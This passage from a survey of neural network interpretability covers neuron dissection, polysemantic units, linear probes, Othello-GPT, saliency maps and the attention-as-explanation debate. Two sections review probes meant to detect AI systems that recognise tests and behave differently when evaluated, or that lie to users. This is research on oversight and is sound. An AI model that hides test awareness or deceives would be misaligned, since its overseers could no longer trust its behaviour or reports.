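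The automatic method matched fewer units than people did. MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, lists 99 of the 256 last-layer units in one AlexNet as matching a concept. These units cover only 61 concepts because many match the same one. Six match trees, for example. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found 774 object detectors in the last layer of ResNet, a much deeper network, but they covered only 84 kinds of object.

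*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low. It does sound low, but the score also depends on how much of the images a concept covers. If trees cover 5% of the pixels and a unit highlights 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, even if the unit highlights nothing but trees. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a unit that scored only 0.09 for airplanes. Yet the unit distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate set of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and the network's training had included no airplane labels.

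So a low score doesn't rule out a useful detector, but calling a unit a "detector" still overstates how reliably it identifies an object. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity and found that the most selective units in AlexNet missed many examples of their object, responded to many other things, or both.

The best result from Network Dissection is that single units in image networks are more meaningful than random mixtures of units, and so are worth studying. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures looked just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activation space of the last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all 256 units. The new coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, even though the network would give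 exactly the same outputs if its next layer undid the rotation.

The features also depended on the training task. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, because its inputs were never in colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

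A single synthesised image can suggest too narrow an explanation of what a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the image synthesised for one unit had eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a texture like fur. The top-activating photographs were mostly of dogs, but included a spoon with similar colour and texture.

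The images synthesised for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. This unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it is hard to think of a visual property that these share but most other objects lack. Olah and others later called units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic, and this one became the standard example. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* questions whether synthesised images show any meaning at all, because they vary with the starting noise and the exact objective. That is a fair objection to the images alone, but photographs of cats and photographs of cars also activate the unit.

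Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found that most of NETtalk's units contributed to several regularities. The image networks were more puzzling because some of their units seemed to have a single clear function while others in the same layer did not. The usual explanation is superposition. Network Dissection could easily miss that a unit responded to several things, because it kept only the highest-scoring label for each unit. One unit it examined responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

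### Quotation marks, line lengths and sentiment

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) plotted the activations of single units over the text as recurrent networks read it. The networks were trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux operating system's source code. One unit switched on at an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Another unit's activation started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break, which helps predict the next break. Most units had no obvious function. Barez and colleagues note that this and similar work also found units that track brackets, negation and sentence structure.

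The best-known unit of this kind is OpenAI's sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They gave it no sentiment labels, but one unit's activation was high after positive text and low after negative text. With a single threshold on this unit, they classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a high value while the network generated text, the new reviews were mostly positive, and when they held it at a low value, the reviews were mostly negative.

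Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) showed that the network stored sentiment across many units, not just the sentiment neuron. When they removed that neuron from the inputs to a sentiment classifier, accuracy barely changed. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen units did better than one given only the sentiment neuron. The neuron summarized sentiment very well, but a search for the single best unit can't reveal that other units carry the same information, because it stops once it has found one.

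### Neurons in transformers

Feature visualisation is harder to use on language models, because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on top-activating examples.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP neurons work like entries in a lookup table. In their terms, each neuron has a key, the input weights that determine which inputs activate it, and a value, the vector it adds to the residual stream.

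In one study, annotators examined the 25 text beginnings that most activated each of 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model. They found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television. This resembles the progression from edges to objects in image networks. There was weaker evidence that a neuron's value, the vector it contributes to the layer's output, predicts the next word. In the upper layers, the word that the value favoured most was the actual next word of the neuron's top example at most 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance.

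In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead started with a property and searched for neurons that respond to it. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, and limited each probe to one or a few neurons. They did this for more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

In the middle layers, researchers found neurons that seemed to have a single function. One was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Switching off a French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8%, but switching one off in the largest model raised it by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore respond clearly to something and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

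In the early layers, by contrast, several neurons responded to "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. On a wider range of text, however, each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons identified "social security" almost perfectly, because few other phrases activated all three. This is an example of Hinton's distributed representation in a language model. In 2026, researchers again disputed the share of neurons that are truly mixed in this way.

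No one can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, in three steps. In the explain step, GPT-4 received texts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on every token, and wrote a short description such as "references to films". In the simulate step, GPT-4 received only this description and new texts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. In the score step, the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

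Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the neuron has no short explanation, that GPT-4 missed it, or that GPT-4 simulated the neuron badly from a good explanation. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4 was not the only problem. The lasting contribution was the scoring method, which made explanations testable.

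### How examples and synthesised images mislead

The top-activating examples cover only the extreme end of a neuron's range. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) collected texts that produced at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation in GPT-2 small and grouped them by what the neuron was responding to. For one neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 of that neuron's texts at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no example of the rare behaviour, and would then reasonably conclude that the neuron had only the common one.

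A probe can mislead in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data, but titles made up less than half of all the tokens that activated it. Most of the others were section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they had hardly affected the neuron's score.

The explanation can also depend on which texts the researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons of BERT, an early transformer, in several datasets. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often shared a clear theme, but its top sentences in another dataset had a different theme, and either theme would have seemed a convincing explanation on its own.

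More data does not solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues searched 300 million tokens for text that activated a neuron in their smallest model, and found many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The larger search gave a more accurate list of the neuron's strongest triggers but a much worse impression of what it usually responds to. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations helps, but someone still has to choose the texts.

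Synthesised images don't depend on a dataset, but they can misrepresent how a network processes natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified an image network so that feature visualisation produced pictures of their choosing, while the network's behaviour on photographs hardly changed. They added units that distinguish synthesised images from natural ones and change the result only for the synthesised ones.

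The researchers also found that a standard, unmodified network processes synthesised images very differently from photographs. This is a bigger worry than the trick, because nobody builds ordinary networks to deceive their examiners. A unit can respond strongly to a synthesised image for reasons that have little to do with its response to photographs, so the method must include checking the image against photographs, as Olah and colleagues did with the dog-fur unit.

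## Training classifiers to decode information from activations

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, in a whole layer of activations at once. When they collect top-activating examples, they instead start with a unit and look for the property it responds to. Because probing doesn't require any single unit to have a clear meaning, it also works on distributed representations.

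### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with no hidden units that takes a layer's activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W has one row of weights for each class, and b has one constant for each class. For a yes-or-no property, the classifier tests whether the component of h along one direction is above a threshold.

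To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through a trained network and store the activations. They then adjust the probe's parameters, W and b, so that its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the network. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

Alain and Bengio trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image network, to identify the object in a photograph. The error fell from 99% at the pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Part of this drop occurred because they averaged each channel over the whole picture to save memory, which gave the probe only three numbers at the input but 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks where each probe received 1,024 numbers.

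A later layer can't contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, because everything it receives comes through that layer. It can only make the information easier to read. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file in hexadecimal code. The printout has at least as much information, but a person couldn't quickly find the lion in it. Even an untrained network can sometimes make information easier to read. On handwritten digits, one with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

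Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed recurrent networks that compress a sentence into one vector and then reproduce it. A classifier given that vector could tell which of two words came first in up to 91% of cases. Accuracy was still 70% when the classifier was given only the average of the word vectors, which doesn't depend on word order. Some words usually come before others, so a classifier can guess the order from the words alone.

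Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten such tasks and included an untrained network among their comparisons. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for four of the tasks and one type of recurrent network:

| Task | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Network trained to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
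| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Whether two words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |

The 89.5% accuracy for tense is weak evidence that the network learned to track the main verb, because training the network added only 0.3 points. In 95% of the test sentences, most verbs have the same tense as the main verb, so a classifier can do well without finding it. The result for the subject's number is better evidence of learning, because training added 4.5 points.

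### Syntax trees and layers in BERT

By 2019, BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, had become the main subject of probing. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked in its activations for whole syntax trees. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "was" comes right after "store". In the tree, however, "was" is one step from "chef" and four steps from "store", as *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains. The probe is a single matrix B, the same for all sentences, which should make the squared distance between any two words' vectors equal the number of steps between them:

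‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ steps between word i and word j

Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of steps between two nodes. If every step has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem four steps lead to a point at distance 2, and the squared distance is 4.

Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a recurrent language model, but not for baselines such as ELMo's input vectors, which represent each word without its context. The recovered trees were approximate. Some attached "the" to a verb, which no parser would do, but verbs stayed near their subjects in the tree even when several other nouns came between them in the sentence.

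In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked which layers make each kind of information available. For each task, they trained a series of probes, giving each probe one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the score. They then summarised the task by the average layer, weighted by these improvements. If layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 5 adds 5 and the others add none, the result is (1 × 10 + 5 × 5) ÷ 15, or about 2.3.

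Probes on the 24-layer version of BERT identified parts of speech in earlier layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) in later ones. The 12-layer version had the same general order. This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes with access to only the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. With access to higher layers, they changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, but only after they had identified Toronto as what "he" had "smoked".

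### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it can learn the task itself. If the activations identify the word "walk", a probe can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the network represents nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. For example, "walk" might be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a number. Since the tags follow no grammatical rule, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

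A linear probe on ELMo's first layer identified the correct part of speech for 97.2% of words and the random tag for 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with 1,000 hidden units raised part-of-speech accuracy only to 97.3% but random-tag accuracy to 92.8%, so selectivity fell to 4.5. Reducing the hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

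Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control task measures only the probe. This criticism is fair because the control task is easier on any layer where the word's identity is easy to read, so selectivity depends on both the layer and the probe.

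Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

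### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses it, by removing the information and checking BERT's word predictions. For a single direction w, the removal is

new h = h − (h · w ÷ ‖w‖²) w

With the activations (1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has a strength of zero. Other directions may still carry the same information, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for the 12-layer BERT's final layer, in per cent:

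| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Part of speech clearly matters. When it was removed, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" in some sentences. A probe could also find the starts of phrases quite well, but removing this information did no harm, perhaps because BERT uses it only in earlier layers. The evidence is weak for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependencies matter too, because removing them took out 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

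BERT scored 94% in this test because it could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions cut it to 55%.

The same method gives a different picture of BERT's layers. Tenney and colleagues had found that part-of-speech information appears earliest, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12 when the word was visible. When the word was hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at the last layer. Their order therefore describes where information becomes easy to read, which may be far from where the model uses it.

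Amnesic probing removes only the information a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated information. Barez and colleagues add that a model whose behaviour doesn't change after the removal may still use the information, since it may have a second copy.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

One of the clearest successes of probing involves a transformer that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training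 games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This suggested that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

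To test whether Othello-GPT used this representation, researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped. They then took as many of the model's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors after the change, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

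Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the representation was linear after all. They relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, which raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

The colours had been hard to decode because they depend on two facts. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is the current player, or if it is "yours" and White is the current player. A single threshold unit can't compute this, for the same reason that it can't detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, but a probe with hidden units can. The probe that Li and colleagues used was therefore probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. They were right that the model represented the board, but wrong about how, because they had labelled the discs by colour while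 the model represented them as "mine" or "yours".

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. This method produced 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated one. They could also make the model treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could sometimes be decoded from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for late positions, although editing its board representation still changed its moves there. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello, all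 seven represented the board, with up to 99% accuracy when measured with a method that needs no labelled boards.

### Probes for test awareness

Othello suits probing because a short program can compute the correct board for every game. Researchers also want to know whether a language model has recognised that it is being tested, because it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use, but they have no program that can compute this. They have to choose some examples where they think the model recognises a test and others where they think it doesn't, and the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

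*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to build a probe. The probe's direction is the average activation in testing contexts minus the average in ordinary use. In one pair of training examples, a user asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, and the answer is yes in one example and no in the other. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, and compared them with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

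Such comparisons are necessary because test questions look different from ordinary requests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the probes depend heavily on the prompt's format and can't reliably separate it from the fact of being tested. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) therefore uses "evaluation awareness" in a much weaker sense than the name suggests, to mean only information that separates the two kinds of prompt in one benchmark.

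Probe scores also correlate poorly with what models write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes for six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats with a peak AUROC above 0.7. A language model that read the outputs found no mention of being tested in at least 94% of them, and its scores barely correlated with the probes'. The models may recognise tests without saying so, or the probes may detect the difference between chats and, for example, maths problems. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream made the models write more about being evaluated, so the direction can affect what they write. This doesn't show that they rely on it when nobody adds it.

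A stricter test is to predict what a particular model will do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well ten probes predicted when a model would output a marker used as the sign of test awareness. The best had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. Four directions built from contrasting examples had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, around chance. One of these reached 0.93 on a single benchmark but fell below chance on ordinary chats, so a good score on one benchmark is little evidence of a good score on another.

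### Probes for deception

Some deception probes have achieved perfect scores. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model that separated honest answers from lies. After training on geography, it had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history as well. But each subject had only twelve facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template. If the template reveals which answers are lies, a classifier given only the prompt could do just as well. Testing such a classifier would repeat the check Rosenberg made in 1987, when he looked for his vowel map in the spellings alone.

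Probes have more trouble with larger changes of setting. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive had reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In another study, average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of task fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, even though the training never targeted the probe. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing because the probe tends to rank lies and truths the wrong way round.

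*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for such reversals. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the one it is about to give, so a probe can learn to detect either. When the model lies, the two differ, and a probe that learned to detect the upcoming answer gets every case backwards. Probes trained only on examples where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer in deceptive contexts. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. The activations still distinguished true from false, but probes could learn the distinction only when their training examples included lies.

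## Saliency maps and attention weights as explanations of single outputs

A probe shows what information a layer contains across many inputs. Researchers use attribution methods to find out why a network produced a single output, such as labelling one photograph "horse". These methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. A picture of the scores, with one per pixel, is called a saliency map or heatmap.

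### Gradients and flat regions

The simplest score is the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "horse" on image x, then

saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂x_i

The gradient for pixel i is the rate at which the horse score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes it for every pixel in one pass. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, which can be very different from what produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a one-input network whose output levels off. The problem is easier to see with a second input:

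F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1x₂

F rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1, then stays flat. It is 0 at (0, 0) and 1.1 at (2, 1), and x₁ accounts for 1 of that 1.1. But at (2, 1) the gradient is 0 for x₁, which is in the flat region, and 0.1 for x₂, so using the gradient as the explanation attributes the whole increase to x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input doesn't change this, since 2 × 0 is 0.

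Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients instead. This method starts from a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

From a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and x₁ scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for x₂ is 0.1 throughout, so x₂ scores 0.1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which is 1.1 here. This property is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral.

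But the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), where F is already 1, x₁ scores 0. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. Reasonable methods can also give different scores from the same baseline. If F is instead the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while a method based on Shapley values, from economics, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective.

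Their method did find real faults. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the architecture combined atom and bond information. It also showed that a network for classifying questions used the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### A classifier that read the source tag

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

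R_i = Σ_j (z_ij ÷ Σ_i z_ij) R_j

Here R is a unit's relevance and z_ij is what unit i contributes to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two units, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used this method to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, a linear classifier that works on statistics of small image patches. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

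The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the network. The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions.

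The neural network had a different flaw. It had learned to treat plain blue padding at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. Its input had to be square, so software padded the pictures, and the padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the flaw when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only after an algorithm grouped similar heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

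In both cases, the heatmap suggested the explanation and editing the picture confirmed it. The source tag was also easy to spot because it was separate from the horse. If a classifier relied on the texture of the horse's coat and ignored the animal's shape, the heatmap would still highlight the horse, and most people would see nothing wrong.

The explanation also depends on the method. For a network that played Breakout, relevance maps highlighted the ball and, later in training, the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the bricks. Gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball, where a change in its position would have mattered most, but not the tunnel.

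### Maps that survive randomised weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as before, the map can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

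Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. These two methods had been popular partly because their maps were sharp and followed the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced similar images.

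With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the image itself, so the outline appears whatever the gradients are.

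In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of handwritten digits, so someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object and trained networks to label only one of them. On this test, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map clearly differed from the map it produced for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it, so the original test may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation. Passing the original test also doesn't show that a map is right, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Researchers still use the test, for example on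 a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### What an attention weight shows

Attention seemed to make such methods unnecessary for language, because the network itself computes weights over the words. An attention weight is the share of one position's value vector in the mixture a head copies to another position. It does not measure how much the first position affects the output. If a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their values along some direction are 0.1 and 5, the first word contributes 0.09 in that direction and the second 0.5. The vector at a word's position may also contain information from other words, and information can reach the output without passing through that head.

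Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads of the 12-layer BERT. Some mostly attended to the previous or next token. To test for grammar, the researchers took the word that received the most attention from a head as its answer. They compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

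| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive to its noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads raises the results somewhat, but can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. No one had trained these heads on grammar. Another head linked expressions that refer to the same thing, and chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. No single head handled grammar as a whole. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes mixed evidence on whether single heads or combinations of heads encode complex relations.

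In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a piece of text, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Clark and colleagues computed gradients for the attention weights and found that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator barely affected BERT's output. They suggested that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. For instance, the direct-object head attends to it for most words that aren't nouns. The largest attention weights in much of BERT therefore explain little about its predictions.

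### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer just before the output.

On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 in a recurrent network, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower in recurrent networks because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there.

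They then shuffled the attention weights, which often hardly changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention was mostly on "waste" and the alternative was on "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times, which means clearly negative. There were exceptions, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

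In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Some of their tasks also didn't need attention. On one set of news articles, for example, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

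Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending differently. These adversaries succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although their attention usually couldn't differ as much as the edited weights had. They then gave the attention weights to a simple network that sees each word on its own, to check whether the weights identify useful words. Its F1 scores were:

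| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

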